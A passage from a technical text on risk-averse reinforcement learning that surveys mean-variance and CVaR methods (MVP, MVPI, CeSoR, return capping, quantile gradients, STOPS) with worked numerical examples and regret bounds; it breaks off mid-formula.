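A single observed transition gives an unbiased estimate of the expected next value, but not of the next value's CVaR. One transition is enough for CVaR if the agent chooses the threshold as part of its action. Ruszczyński and Zhang describe this construction for nested CVaR, then propose a different one-step measure, the expected value of the worst of N independently drawn next states. To estimate this measure, the agent needs a simulator that can draw several next states from the same state and action. With N = 2, the measure equals 1.9 failures in the ten-step example, because the chance that at least one of two draws fails is 0.19 at each step.

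They also prove a bound on regret, the total amount by which the agent falls short of the best policy while it learns. After K runs of H steps each, the regret is with high probability at most of order

d^(3/2) H N^(H−1) √K,

where d is the number of features that describe a state and action, and logarithmic factors are left out. The proof assumes that the costs and risks are linear in these features. With N = 2, the factor N^(H−1) is 512 for ten steps and about 5.6 × 10¹⁴ for fifty. Taking the worst of N draws can multiply a probability by up to N, and over H − 1 transitions these factors multiply, much like the weights that made the simple gradient estimate diverge on Cliffwalk.

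## Mean-variance problems and the search over one auxiliary number

Per-step variance, like nested risk, needs no record of past rewards, because it depends only on how often each reward occurs. The difficulty is that the mean sits inside it. With R again standing for the reward at a single step, the score is

E[R] − λVar(R) = E[ R − λ(R − E[R])² ].

When the agent changes its action in one state, E[R] shifts, and so does the penalty on every reward in every other state, so this objective is not an ordinary expected reward, although it looks like one. *Mean-Variance Policy Iteration for Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* calls this dependence the policy-dependent-reward issue. Dynamic programming cannot compare two actions if switching between them changes the rewards.

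### Replacing the mean with a number

The way out is an identity for squares. For any number z,

z² = max over y of { 2yz − y² },

because 2yz − y² equals z² − (y − z)², which is largest at y = z. Expanding the variance in the score gives E[R] − λE[R²] + λ(E[R])². Applying the identity to the last term, with z = E[R], turns the score into

max over y of { E[R − λR² + 2λyR] − λy² }.

Once y is fixed, the remaining problem is to maximise the expected value of a changed reward, r − λr² + 2λyr. This reward does not depend on the policy, so any method for ordinary problems applies. Subtracting the constant λy² gives the more readable form r − λ(r − y)², in which y takes the place of the mean.

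With y fixed, the agent in effect aims for a target reward of r = y + 1/(2λ), where the changed reward is highest. The changed reward falls off equally on both sides of this target. In the delivery example, the alley's mean per-step reward is 3.5, so setting y to this mean and λ to 0.1 gives a target of 8.5. A slow delivery worth 10 then has a changed reward of 5.8, while a quick one worth 20 has a changed reward of −7.2 because it is so far above the target.

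Xia and Ma point out the parallel with the CVaR threshold:

| | Mean minus λ times variance | CVaR at level α |
|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary variable | y | η |
| Changed reward | r − λ(r − y)² | η − (1/α)(η − r)₊ |
| Best value for a given policy | The policy's mean | The policy's value-at-risk |

In both columns, the order of the two maximisations doesn't matter, as in Bäuerle and Ott's method. A risk-seeking agent, which maximises the average of its best outcomes, must instead maximise over policies and minimise over thresholds. Xia and Glynn (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes with Long-Run CVaR Criterion*, prove that the solution is then a saddle point, so algorithms for two-player games may find it. Seeking risk is the easier problem here because the average of the best outcomes is concave in the occupancy measure, so any local maximum is also a global one.

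### Alternating between the number and the policy

The obvious algorithm alternates between improving the policy with y fixed and updating y with the policy fixed. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2018) applied this idea to the variance of the whole return G in *A Block Coordinate Ascent Algorithm for Mean-Variance Optimization*, and called their method MVP.

Their main reason was that the gradient of the variance, ∇E[G²] − 2E[G]∇E[G], is hard to estimate. A single run gives an unbiased estimate of E[G] or of ∇E[G], but not of their product. Using the same run for both factors estimates ∇E[G²] instead, so the whole expression becomes −∇E[G²]. An agent trying to lower its variance would then push up the average square of its return. Earlier methods avoided this by keeping running averages that changed at different speeds, but their step sizes were hard to tune and their guarantees held only in the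 limit.

With y in place of one factor, the product disappears. After each run, MVP moves y towards G + 1/(2λ), which is the target described above, and then adjusts the policy parameters in proportion to

(2yG − G²) × Σ ∇log π(a | s),

where the sum covers the actions taken in the run. With constant step sizes of order 1/√N, the expected squared gradient after N runs is also of order 1/√N, for a policy picked at random from the N. This was a real advance over guarantees in the limit, but a small gradient promises only a near-stationary point.

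MVP did well in three small financial problems. In portfolio management, it had a mean return of 29.75 with a standard deviation of 0.33, compared with 29.17 and 1.18 for plain policy gradient. No risk-averse policy can have a higher mean than the best risk-neutral one, so plain policy gradient had apparently not found the risk-neutral optimum.

Zhang, Liu and Whiteson moved the device to the per-step reward. Their method, MVPI, repeats two steps:

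1. Set y to the mean per-step reward of the current policy.
2. Find the policy that maximises the expected changed reward r − λr² + 2λyr.

The score never falls, because step 2 cannot lower it at the current y, and neither can resetting y to the new policy's mean. Step 2 is an ordinary problem, so one can use any risk-neutral method for it, including methods that reuse old experience. Xu and colleagues' STOPS algorithm and the related VARAC use the same technique.

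With a parameterised policy, the theorem for MVPI shows that the scores converge and that the gradient gets arbitrarily close to zero along the way. The theorem already assumes that step 2 finds the best policy for the changed rewards every time, so even a perfect solver for the inner problem does not lead to a global guarantee for the outer one.

The experiments used eight simulated robot tasks in Mujoco, a physics simulator, with random noise added to every action. The practical version set y to the average of recent rewards and took one gradient step at a time, using TD3, a standard method for continuous control. At λ = 1, it beat ordinary TD3 on mean minus variance in six of the eight tasks. The loss in mean reward varied a lot between tasks. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the variance fell by 71% and the mean by only 3%, whereas on Walker2d the variance fell by 88% and the mean by 55%.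 These figures are for the total reward of an episode, although training penalised the per-step variance. On most of these tasks, lowering the per-step variance also lowered the variance of the total reward, which the inequality of Bisi and colleagues suggests but does not guarantee.

### Ten actions, one of them good

A made-up example shows how alternation can fail even when all other conditions are favourable. An agent has one state and ten actions. Nine actions give a reward of 0 and one gives a reward of 2, with no randomness, and λ = 1. Always taking the good action has a mean of 2 and no variance, so it scores 2 and is the best policy.

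If the agent starts by picking all ten actions with equal probability, its mean is 0.2. With y = 0.2, the good action's changed reward is 2 − 4 + 0.8 = −1.2, while each of the others has 0, so the agent drops the good action. Its mean then becomes 0, which lowers the good action's changed reward further, and the method stops.

| y | Changed reward of the nine | Changed reward of the good action | Choice |
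|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 | One of the nine |
| 0.2 | 0 | −1.2 | One of the nine |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | Either |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | The good action |
| 2 | 0 | 6 | The good action |

The score rose from −0.16 to 0, as the theorem guarantees, but the best possible score was 2. The boundary is at y = 0.5, where the target reward is 1, halfway between the two possible rewards. The agent starts above the boundary if it initially picks the good action more than a quarter of the time, so a uniform starting policy works with three actions but fails with ten.

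The same valley traps gradient ascent. If the agent picks the good action with probability p, its score is 4p² − 2p, which is lowest at p = 0.25, where y = 0.5. These points match because, when y equals the current mean, a small change in y has no first-order effect on the score, so the score and the inner problem's objective increase in the same direction. Alternation therefore moves in the same direction as gradient ascent here, but takes larger steps.

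Starting with a high y instead of the mean of some initial policy works in this example, where any start above 0.5 succeeds, but it can fail in others. Suppose the choice is between a sure 0 and a fair coin toss for −1 or 3, with λ = 0.3. The toss has a mean of 1 and a variance of 4, so it scores −0.2, which is worse than the sure 0's score of 0. From a start of y = 3, the agent picks the toss and resets y to 1. With y = 1, the toss still scores −0.2 but the sure 0 scores −0.3, so the agent keeps choosing the toss.

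### Searching the whole range

Since y is a single number, one can try many values of it and keep the best policy. This works better than one might expect. Xia and Ma call y the pseudo mean and E[(R − y)²] the pseudo variance. The pseudo variance exceeds the true variance by exactly (y − μ)², where μ is the policy's true mean, so

score at y = true score − λ(y − μ)².

Plotted against y, each policy's objective is a downward parabola, with the same width for every policy. It peaks at the policy's mean return, where its height equals the policy's true mean-variance score. Solving the ordinary problem at a given y finds the policy whose parabola is highest there. The global optimum is the policy with the highest peak, but alternating between solving for the policy and resetting y to its mean can stop at a lower peak.

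The formula also bounds the loss from searching over a grid of y values. If the values are Δ apart, one of them lies within Δ/2 of the optimal policy's mean, so the best policy found is at most λΔ²/4 short of the optimum. With rewards between 0 and 2, λ = 1 and a spacing of 0.1, the search requires solving 21 ordinary problems, and the loss is at most 0.0025.

Xia and Ma wanted the exact optimum. They write the problem at a fixed y as a linear programme, whose variables are the shares of time spent on each state-action pair. Apart from the term λy², which is the same for every policy, the objective is linear in y. The best policy therefore stays the same over a whole interval of y and changes only at a finite number of critical points. From the current best policy, one can calculate the next critical point directly as the place where some other action starts to look better. (Xia and Ma, who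 minimise costs, describe the resulting curve as convex, but only the separate pieces are. A convex curve would have no suboptimal local minima to worry about.)

Their algorithm removes whole ranges of policies at once, because moving from one critical point to the next would find every peak, but there may be very many. Suppose the policy whose parabola is highest at y has mean μ*. Any policy whose mean μ is closer to y than μ* is has a smaller penalty λ(y − μ)² but still scores lower at y, so its true score must also be lower. Solving the problem at one y therefore rules out every policy with a mean within |y − μ*| of y.

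The algorithm starts with the range from the lowest to the highest reward, solves the problem at the midpoint and removes the interval that the solution rules out. It then repeats this at the midpoint of the highest remaining interval until none are left. In the ten-action example, the first midpoint is y = 1. The good action is optimal there with a mean of 2, which rules out every y from 0 to 2, so the algorithm only has to solve one problem.

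The coin toss takes longer:

| y | Sure 0, score at y | Coin toss, score at y | Means removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.3 | −0.2 | Only 1 |
| 2 | −1.2 | −0.5 | 1 to 3 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 | Only 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.075 | −0.275 | 0 to 1 |
| −0.5 | −0.075 | −0.875 | −1 to 0 |

The first midpoint is the toss's mean, so the solution there removes only a single point. The algorithm still goes on to find the sure 0, then needs two more solutions to prove that nothing is better. In the worst case, the algorithm needs 2|D| + 1 solutions, where |D| is the number of deterministic policies, because each solution removes either a new policy or a whole interval. For two deterministic policies, the limit is five.

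An improved version also uses the fact that no policy can score more than its own mean. Once it has found a policy with a score of, say, −0.2, it can discard all means up to −0.2. This reduces the coin toss to four solutions. In the experiments, the extra rule helped most in large problems with moderate risk aversion.

Xia and Ma tested the algorithm on a shop that decides how much stock to order. With room for four items and λ = 10, there are 120 deterministic policies, and the algorithm needed six solutions, compared with a worst case of 241. A grid fine enough to guarantee a score within 0.01 of the optimum would need about 100. The best policy scored −4.500, but an earlier alternating method could also end at −5.376 or −6.382. The gap between the two methods grew with the shop's capacity, which they tested up to 50 items. At that size there are 51! policies, about 10⁶⁶, so the worst-case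 limit is too large to be useful and the evidence for speed is purely experimental.

The variance in this test understates the risk because it leaves out variation from random demand within a single period. The reward for each stock level and order is already an average over that demand. The method could include this variation, since the changed reward would only need the average squared reward as well as the average reward.

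A more serious limit is that the algorithm requires all rewards and transition probabilities as input. It also assumes a long-run average objective without discounting, and "variance" means that of the reward at a typical step once the process has settled down. Xia and Ma leave discounted problems to future work, but extending the result to reward volatility takes little extra argument. Zhang, Liu and Whiteson note that a discounted problem is equivalent to an average-reward problem in which the process restarts with probability 1 − γ at each step, and the argument about parabolas applies to that problem unchanged.

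Extending the search over y to learning from experience is harder. If the agent knows each policy's mean exactly and each inner solution is within ε of the best, the same inequality keeps the final policy within ε of the global optimum. The search would therefore carry over to learning if a learner could solve ordinary problems reliably, which the global guarantees for risk-neutral policy gradients address.

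### The variance of a whole run

*Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* applies the same method to the total reward G over a fixed number of steps. The changed objective is E[G − λ(G − y)²]. Because the squared term depends on the rewards from the whole run, the agent has to track the remaining amount in its state, as with Bäuerle and Ott's threshold. It starts with y, subtracts each reward as it arrives, and receives a penalty of λ times the square of the final remainder.

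A fine grid for y is still enough, with the same loss of at most λΔ²/4. The NP-hardness that Mannor and Tsitsiklis proved therefore comes from the running totals in the inner problem, not from the search over y.

The study's main algorithm alternates between updating y and updating the policy, and it reaches a local optimum after finitely many rounds. If y ends at a value where two policies tie, the algorithm tries the other policy before stopping. The local optimum is also global if the states and actions form convex sets of real numbers, meaning that every point between two members is also in the set, and if the next state and the reward are both linear in the current state and action, with coefficients that may be random. The curve of best scores against y is then concave, so it has only one peak.

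Investing over several periods meets these conditions because wealth grows in proportion to the amount invested. With one safe and three risky assets over four periods, the algorithm reached the same answer from five starting values of y. A queueing problem also met the conditions, but only because the queue started with a workload between 4 and 6 and ran for four steps, too few for it to become empty or full. The dynamics stop being linear at those limits.

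The stock management problem does not meet the conditions, because orders come in whole items and stock cannot fall below zero. In a ten-period example, the curve had several local optima. When the shop started with at most four items, the algorithm found the global optimum from all five starting values of y. With five to ten items, it sometimes missed the optimum, but always found it from y = 500, which is more than any run could earn. The coin-toss example shows that starting y this high does not work in general.

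The local optima in this example had very similar values, and the study suggests that a local optimum may often be good enough in practice. That seems too hopeful in general, because the worst local optimum in Xia and Ma's shop was more than 40% below the best score, and in the ten-action example the agent gives up the entire reward.

### Thresholds for long-run CVaR

For the CVaR of the reward at a typical step, the global search is simpler still. In a finite problem with fixed rewards, a policy's value-at-risk is always one of the possible rewards, so the search needs to try only those rewards as thresholds and solve at most one ordinary problem per state-action pair. For variance, the candidate means can't be reduced to a similarly short list, because nearly every policy can have a different mean.

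Xia and Glynn proved this but thought it took too much computation, so they developed an alternating method. The method measures the value-at-risk of the current policy, uses it as the threshold, and improves the policy for the changed rewards. They tried it on an investor with 10,000 dollars who can hold six different shares of a risky asset in ten market conditions. At α = 0.34, the method ended at one of two policies, depending on where it started. The better one had a CVaR of −4.43 dollars per period and the other −12.58. The method usually took two or three rounds.

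This problem has 60 states and six actions, so the complete search would solve at most 360 small problems, compared with about 5 × 10⁴⁶ deterministic policies. At this size, there seems to be little reason to risk a worse answer with alternation just to avoid that work. Alternation is easier to justify when the model is unknown or the rewards are continuous.

In *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that knows neither the transition probabilities nor the reward distributions. It learns from a single unbroken run, and at every step it updates a threshold, a table of action values for the changed rewards, and a random policy. With step size a, the threshold rises by aα when the reward is at least as high as the threshold and falls by a(1 − α) otherwise. The two movements balance when a fraction α of rewards lies below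 the threshold, which is then the value-at-risk by definition.

They proved that the threshold keeps up with the value-at-risk of the changing policy, and that the action values keep up with their moving targets even if the agent tries some actions more and more rarely. The second result needs a strong condition, which in their setting means that the system spends more than half of its time in one particular state under every policy. Their machine-replacement experiment does not meet this condition.

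The theorem guarantees only local convergence for the policy itself. If the policy comes close enough to a suitable local optimum late enough in training, it converges to that optimum. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the policy will come that close, or that the optimum it reaches will be good. In a test with two states and two actions, all 30 runs started from a policy with a CVaR of −2.21 at α = 0.1 and found the one with a CVaR of −0.73, but each run took a million steps.

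For global results, Wang, Cao and colleagues point to the search with a known model and to RED, a learning method that Rojas and Lee proved in 2025 converges to the optimal CVaR. The proof assumes a form of uniqueness and requires the agent to keep updating all actions at comparable rates, which rules out a policy that gradually stops exploring. Wang, Cao and colleagues report that in their experiments their method came closer to the optimal CVaR on average than RED did, although their method has a weaker guarantee.

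Long-run CVaR, like per-step variance, does not depend on the order in which rewards arrive. Ten bad days in a row count the same as ten bad days spread over a year. A power company that can survive isolated losses but not a long series of them would need an objective defined on the whole sequence of rewards.

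## What it costs to learn from whole runs

An agent can estimate per-step variance or long-run CVaR from separate transitions, but static CVaR depends on how complete runs rank. A run of 1,000 steps may go well for 990 of them and still end among the worst 5%, so the agent doesn't know whether a run belongs in that group until it ends. Value-based methods can avoid this problem by adding a threshold to the state, but the most popular methods for CVaR are policy gradients, which usually update the policy only after a run ends.

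### The gradient of CVaR

Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, derived the gradient by differentiating an integral over the tail. A shorter route starts from the formula of Rockafellar and Uryasev at its best threshold, the value-at-risk q:

CVaR = q − (1/α) E[(q − G)₊].

A change of policy also moves q. But q is the threshold at which the expression peaks, so a small shift in q has no first-order effect, and one can hold q fixed and differentiate only the expectation. The probability of a run is a product of action probabilities, which depend on the policy parameters, and transition probabilities, which do not. The gradient of its logarithm is therefore the sum of ∇log π(a | s) over the steps of the run, and

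∇CVaR = (1/α) E[ 1{G ≤ q} (G − q) Σ ∇log π(a | s) ].

The factor 1{G ≤ q} is 1 for runs in the worst fraction α and 0 for the rest. In those worst runs G − q is never positive, so each update makes their actions less likely, and the runs with the lowest returns have the most influence. In practice, the agent collects a batch of N runs, replaces q with the batch's α-quantile and averages over the batch.

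Subtracting q is essential. In an ordinary policy gradient one can subtract any constant from the return, or none, without changing the average. Here, Tamar and colleagues proved that leaving q out can make the error arbitrarily large. The earlier example with two slot-machine arms shows the effect. If the agent picks arm B with probability 0.75 and α = 0.5, then q = 3, and the worst half of outcomes consists of zeros from B (probability 0.075), ones from A (0.25) and threes from B (0.175). The formula gives

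2 × (0.075 × (−3)/0.75 + 0.25 × (−2)/(−0.25)) = 3.4,

which is the true slope. Without q, the same calculation gives −0.6, so the agent would move away from the better arm.

Because the batch quantile is an estimate of q, the gradient estimate has a bias of order 1/√N. Tamar and colleagues proved that the method converges to a local optimum for continuous returns if the batches keep growing. The growth can be slow, for example (log i)⁴ runs at update i. They tested the method on Tetris with α = 0.05. The agent reached a higher CVaR but a lower average score, mainly by leaving fewer deep gaps in the stack. Such gaps can earn many points once filled, but they make the stack taller.

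### Most of the data goes unused

Suppose α = 0.05 and each update uses 400 runs of 1,000 steps. Only 20 runs enter the gradient, so 380,000 of the 400,000 steps only help estimate the batch quantile q. One of the 20 runs also contributes nothing to the gradient, because its return G equals q and its weight G − q is zero.

With 20 runs instead of 400, the estimate is about 4.5 times as noisy if individual runs vary equally. The agent would need 8,000 runs, or 8 million steps, per update to get 400 runs into the tail. Many published experiments use far fewer. In one Tetris test, Tamar and colleagues used 200 runs per update at α = 0.01, which leaves two in the tail. Importance sampling, which draws bad runs more often and corrects for this with weights, made learning converge more than twice as fast in that test.

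The noise also grows with the length of the run. The formula multiplies G − q by a sum with one term per step. These terms are uncorrelated and average to zero, so the variance of the sum grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. Going from 100 steps to 1,000 makes the sum's standard deviation about 3.2 times as large, even if the spread of returns stays the same. Every action in a run also gets the same weight, so in a 1,000-step run, a mistake at step 700 counts against the other 999 actions as much as against itself. *Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025) notes that ordinary policy gradients reduce this problem by judging each action only on the rewards that follow it, and by comparing these rewards with the value of the state.

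### Ties and blindness to success

A larger batch reduces noise, but it does not help when the worst runs all have the same return. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, call this a tail barrier. For example, if the worst 25% of runs all return −32 and α = 0.05, then q is −32. The indicator removes every run above q, and runs equal to q have zero weight, so the gradient is zero.

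Sampling error could in principle rescue the agent, since an unlucky batch may put the quantile above the barrier. Greenberg and colleagues proved that for a barrier of width b, the probability of this happening within n updates is at most

n × exp(−2N(b − α)²).

With N = 400, b = 0.25 and α = 0.05, the bound on the probability of escape is below one in ten million even over a million updates. Larger batches make escape less likely because they estimate the quantile more accurately. The bound is uninformative for narrow barriers, because at b = 0.1 it exceeds 1 after eight updates.

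Tamar and colleagues thought discrete rewards mattered little in practice, because one can add a small amount of random noise to the return. The noise restores the gradient, but the gradient is only about as large as the noise, so plain gradient ascent would barely move. They saw no problem in Tetris, perhaps because its scores take many values and training began from a policy that could already play.

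The agent also never learns from its best runs, a problem Greenberg and colleagues call blindness to success. Without tied returns, this only slows learning, since the agent can still improve by avoiding what it did in the worst runs. When there is also a tail barrier, the agent stops learning altogether.

Their Guarded Maze shows how this happens. The agent earns 16 points for reaching the target and loses one for each of the first 32 steps. On the short path, it has a 20% chance of meeting a guard, which subtracts 32 points on average. The short path has the best mean return, but the long path has a better CVaR at α = 0.05. Early in training, the agent learns from the CVaR gradient to avoid the guard, and at one point about half of all runs in a batch reach the target by the long path. None of these runs is ever among the worst 5%. After about ten updates, the worst runs in most batches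 are those where the agent wanders until time runs out and scores exactly −32. The gradient is then zero, and the agent ends up never reaching the target.

### Sampling dangerous conditions

Greenberg and colleagues combine two changes in a method called CeSoR. The first is to lower the risk level, α, gradually. Training starts at α = 1, which uses every run, and α falls linearly to its target over the first 80% of updates. With a target of 0.05, α is still 0.525 halfway through the decline.

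The other change is to train the agent on more of the bad runs. The trainer controls some of the conditions of the simulation, such as how often the guard is present. After each batch, the method shifts the distribution of these conditions towards those that produced the worst runs. It then draws 80% of the next batch from the shifted distribution and 20% from the original one, and weights the runs to correct for the shift. For example, if it raises the guard's probability from 0.2 to 0.6, each run with a guard gets a weight of 0.2/0.6 = 1/3, and each run without one gets 0.8/0.4 = 2. Greenberg and colleagues proved that sampling exactly from the tail would reduce the variance of the gradient to at most α times its former value. The reduction is smaller in practice because the sampler can only approximate the tail.

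| Method in the Guarded Maze | Mean | CVaR, α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | 4 | −63 |
| CVaR policy gradient | −32 | −32 |
| CeSoR | 2 | −7 |

Both parts were necessary. With the gradual risk level alone, the agent learned the short path while α was high and had stopped trying the long path by the time α was low enough for the guard to matter. When the agent used only targeted sampling, it still failed to learn from successful runs.

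In a driving game, the agent followed an erratic car that braked hard in about 4% of runs. At α = 0.01, CeSoR had a 28% lower CVaR cost than the other methods and avoided the risk-neutral agent's rare collisions. In another test, the agent rented servers for a website whose demand peaked suddenly in about one of every 72 runs. CeSoR's CVaR cost was 44% lower than the risk-neutral agent's and 17% lower than the plain CVaR gradient's. The plain CVaR gradient always kept eight servers running, while CeSoR usually kept five and added more when demand peaked.

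These large improvements depend on being able to choose the conditions, which is easy in a simulator but often impossible elsewhere. On real roads, for example, a trainer can schedule more driving at dangerous hours but cannot make other drivers brake.

### Borrowing from a risk-neutral policy

Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization*, start from the observation that many tasks require caution only in some states. A driver on an empty motorway has no reason to act differently from a risk-neutral one. Their policy is

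π(a | s) = w(s) π′(a | s) + (1 − w(s)) πⁿ(a | s),

where πⁿ is a risk-neutral policy, π′ is an adjustable one and w(s) is a learned weight. The CVaR gradient trains π′ and w. An ordinary method trains πⁿ on all the stored transitions, including those from good runs. Because πⁿ reaches the goal fairly often, the worst runs are also less likely to tie.

In a small maze with a short risky path and a longer safe one, the cautious policy differs from the risk-neutral one mainly at the start. The learned weight w was high only near there, as intended. The plain CVaR gradient failed in this maze. The mixture learned the safe path, but it had started with the optimal risk-neutral policy. With the mixture, two simulated walking robots, HalfCheetah and Ant, also learned to avoid noisy regions, while with the plain gradient they stayed near the starting point. At α = 0.2, the plain gradient used only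 three of the 15 runs in each update.

In these robot tasks, the noise had a mean of zero and both directions were designed to be equally good on average, so avoiding the noise didn't lower the average reward. Mead and colleagues tested a harder case with Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. Landing on the right earned 70 extra points on average but with a lot of noise, so a risk-neutral policy would land on the right and a cautious one on the left. The mixture learned the risk-neutral policy.

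### Capping good returns

Mead and colleagues keep every run but cap its return at C, so the agent maximises E[min(G, C)]. In the threshold formula, (η − G)₊ = η − min(G, η), so maximising CVaR with a fixed threshold η is the same as maximising the average return capped at η. If C equals the value-at-risk of the best CVaR policy, any policy that maximises the average capped return also maximises CVaR. The agent receives the capped return step by step, so it can use standard policy-gradient tools.

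The right cap is unknown before training, so the method moves C towards the current policy's value-at-risk after each update, but never below a chosen minimum. The mean-variance methods of the previous section alternate in the same way, and this method can get stuck for the same reason. In the two-arm example, an agent that mostly picks arm A has a value-at-risk of 1. With C = 1, A scores 1 and B scores 0.9, so the agent stays with A. The best policy's value-at-risk is 3, and with C = 3, A still scores 1 but B scores 2.7. B would score higher than A at any cap above about 1.11, but the agent can't learn this from A's returns.

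Mead and colleagues suggest a minimum slightly above the CVaR of a policy that does nothing. In a version of the Guarded Maze where every step costs a point, this worked well. They trained each method six times at α = 0.05:

| Method | Safe path | Risky path | Never reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR policy gradient | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| PPO on the worst runs only | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Return capping | 6 | 0 | 0 |

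In a betting game where the agent had an 80% chance of winning each bet, an agent trained with the plain CVaR gradient learned to bet nothing. Capping did better than both alternatives. On a simulated road network, capping and PPO on the worst runs performed about equally, except that in two of the eight PPO attempts the agent never learned to reach the destination.

The results depend heavily on the minimum cap. In both mazes, setting it to the theoretically correct value made learning worse. Mead and colleagues suggest that a high cap led the agent to the short path before it had found the longer one, whereas a low cap made it indifferent to path length at first and so kept it exploring. A cap that gives the right optimum can therefore still make that optimum hard to reach. In Lunar Lander, the do-nothing minimum did not work reliably. Setting a good minimum required the CVaR of a risk-neutral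 policy, which took another 400,000 steps to train.

### Learning from quantiles

Luo and Delage use the fact that CVaR at level α is the average of the values-at-risk at all levels from 0 to α. They combine the usual CVaR gradient with a second estimate based on these quantiles, without changing the objective. Value-at-risk has a valid step-by-step decomposition, so every transition can contribute.

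For each run, the method draws a risk level between 0 and α and looks up the predicted quantile of the return at that level. If that quantile is −8 and the first reward is −1, the rest of the run must return −7 (without discounting). In the next state, the method continues with the risk level whose predicted quantile is −7. An action gains credit if its reward plus a randomly drawn prediction for the next state exceeds the current quantile, and loses credit otherwise, so good runs also affect the policy.

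Luo and Delage compared the methods over ten random seeds with only 20 runs per update, which leaves two to four in the tail. In a maze, return capping earned high returns but missed the safe path with some seeds, even though it had the correct cap. The quantile method found the path quickly and kept to it. In Lunar Lander with zero-mean noise on the right, only the quantile method came close to always landing on the left. A method by Kim and Min, which predicts during a run whether that run will end in the tail, failed in both tasks. The comparisons used simpler versions of some methods than the original papers did, so the ranking might change with more tuning.

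None of the four remedies guarantees the best policy for static CVaR:

| Remedy | Theoretical support |
|---|---|
| Targeted sampling with a gradual risk level | Convergence to a local optimum for continuous returns |
| Policy mixing | Experiments rather than an optimality theorem |
| Return capping | The correct optimum if the cap is correct, but no guarantee of finding either |
| Quantile gradients | The same local convergence as the plain CVaR gradient if the quantile term fades out; otherwise an open question |

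Assuming that returns are continuous rules out the tied returns that motivated CeSoR. Muni and colleagues add that most CVaR policy gradient methods search only policies that depend on the current state, although the best policy may also depend on past rewards. Return capping is an exception because it includes the running total of rewards in the state.

### How the data requirement grows with the horizon

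Better algorithms can make learning from whole runs more efficient, but some of the difficulty comes from the objective itself. The clearest example is the entropic measure, which weights a run with return G by exp(−βG). If returns lie between 0 and H, the weights of two runs can differ by a factor of up to e^(βH), which is about 485 million for β = 1 and H = 20.

Suppose every run returns 20 except for a disaster that returns 0 and has a probability of one in 485 million. With β = 1, this possibility lowers the entropic score from 20 to 19.31, but lowers the mean by only 0.00000004. An agent that has never seen the disaster cannot know whether it is possible, and would need hundreds of millions of runs to have a good chance of seeing it. No algorithm can avoid this if it learns only from whole runs.

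Fei, Yang and colleagues (2020) proved a general result of this kind in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*. They studied regret, the total shortfall from the best policy during learning, for runs of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1. If an algorithm's regret grows like √T over T steps, it must also grow exponentially with β and H in the worst case. In ordinary reinforcement learning, regret grows only polynomially with H.

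Their own algorithms did much worse than this lower bound requires. One has a regret of at most order

(e^(3βH²) − 1)/(βH²) × √(H³S²AT),

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and logarithmic factors are left out. (Here β is positive for risk aversion; Fei and colleagues use the opposite sign.) The exponent contains H² instead of H. With β = 0.1 and H = 10, the weights of two runs differ by a factor of at most 2.7, but the first factor in the bound is about a trillion.

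*Exponential Bellman Equation and Improved Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) traced much of this gap to weaknesses in the algorithms and their analysis. The entropic Bellman equation contains the logarithm of an expected exponential. Taking the exponential of both sides leaves an ordinary expected value, which is easier to analyse. Using this form and a new exploration bonus, the paper removed a factor of e^(βH²) from the upper bound. For β = 1 and H = 20, that factor is more than 10¹⁷³. The remaining exponential growth is unavoidable if β stays fixed as runs get longer. If β shrinks in proportion to 1/H, e^(βH) stays constant.

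CVaR is less demanding, because it multiplies the probability of a run by at most 1/α, however long the run is. At α = 0.05, the disaster above lowers CVaR by less than one millionth. But CVaR can still take many more runs to estimate than the mean. Suppose a run returns 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise. For p below α, CVaR is 1 − p/α, so if the CVaR of two policies differs by ε, their failure probabilities differ by αε. If p is about α/2, the agent needs roughly 1/(2αε²) runs per policy to reduce the sampling error to the size of this difference. With α = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, that is about 1,000 runs, and a reliable comparison takes several times more. By the same standard, detecting a difference of ε in the mean takes at most about 25 runs.

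This calculation does not depend on the length of the run. If returns range from 0 to H instead of 0 to 1, the same absolute accuracy takes H² times as many runs, which is still far from exponential growth. Learning a policy also requires exploring alternatives, so it takes more runs than comparing two fixed policies.

Return capping and quantile gradients use every run, but they cannot remove the factor of 1/α in this example, because it comes from the rarity of failures. CeSoR can remove it, because its trainer makes failures more common. An agent can also do better when a rare failure consists of common events. If a run fails only when four independent mishaps all occur, each with a probability of 0.3, fewer than 1% of runs fail, but the agent can estimate the probability of each mishap from a few hundred transitions and multiply the estimates.

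## Learning from short pieces of experience

An agent that learns from separate transitions doesn't have to wait for a run to end or depend on the few runs that land in the tail. STOPS (Short-Term Volatility-controlled Policy Search), which Xu and colleagues proposed to remove both of the obstacles they identified, learns this way. They first posted the paper in January 2022. The version published later that year, *TOPS* (Xu, Lyu and colleagues, 2022), changes "Short-Term" to "Transition-based" but presents the same method.

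STOPS maximises the mean per-step reward minus λ times the reward volatility. Bisi and colleagues introduced this measure of volatility in 2020 in the finance track of IJCAI, an AI conference. They argued that it captures short-term risk better than the variance of the return does, and that it leads to smoother runs. Limiting volatility makes sense for a trading desk that has to cover each day's loss that day, even if the year ends well. Their algorithm improved the policy directly, which requires two independent samples to estimate the square of the mean. Xu and colleagues avoid the need for two samples by using the auxiliary variable y, as MVPI does.

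### One iteration

Each iteration of STOPS has five steps:

1. Follow the current policy and collect a batch of T transitions.
2. Set y to the average reward in the batch.
3. Replace every reward r with the changed reward r − λr² + 2λyr.
4. Train a network, the critic, to estimate Q for the changed rewards.
5. Improve the policy once, with either the natural policy gradient or PPO.

Single transitions are enough for step 4 because the critic uses temporal-difference learning. It moves its estimate of Q(s, a) towards

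(1 − γ) × changed reward + γQ(s′, a′),

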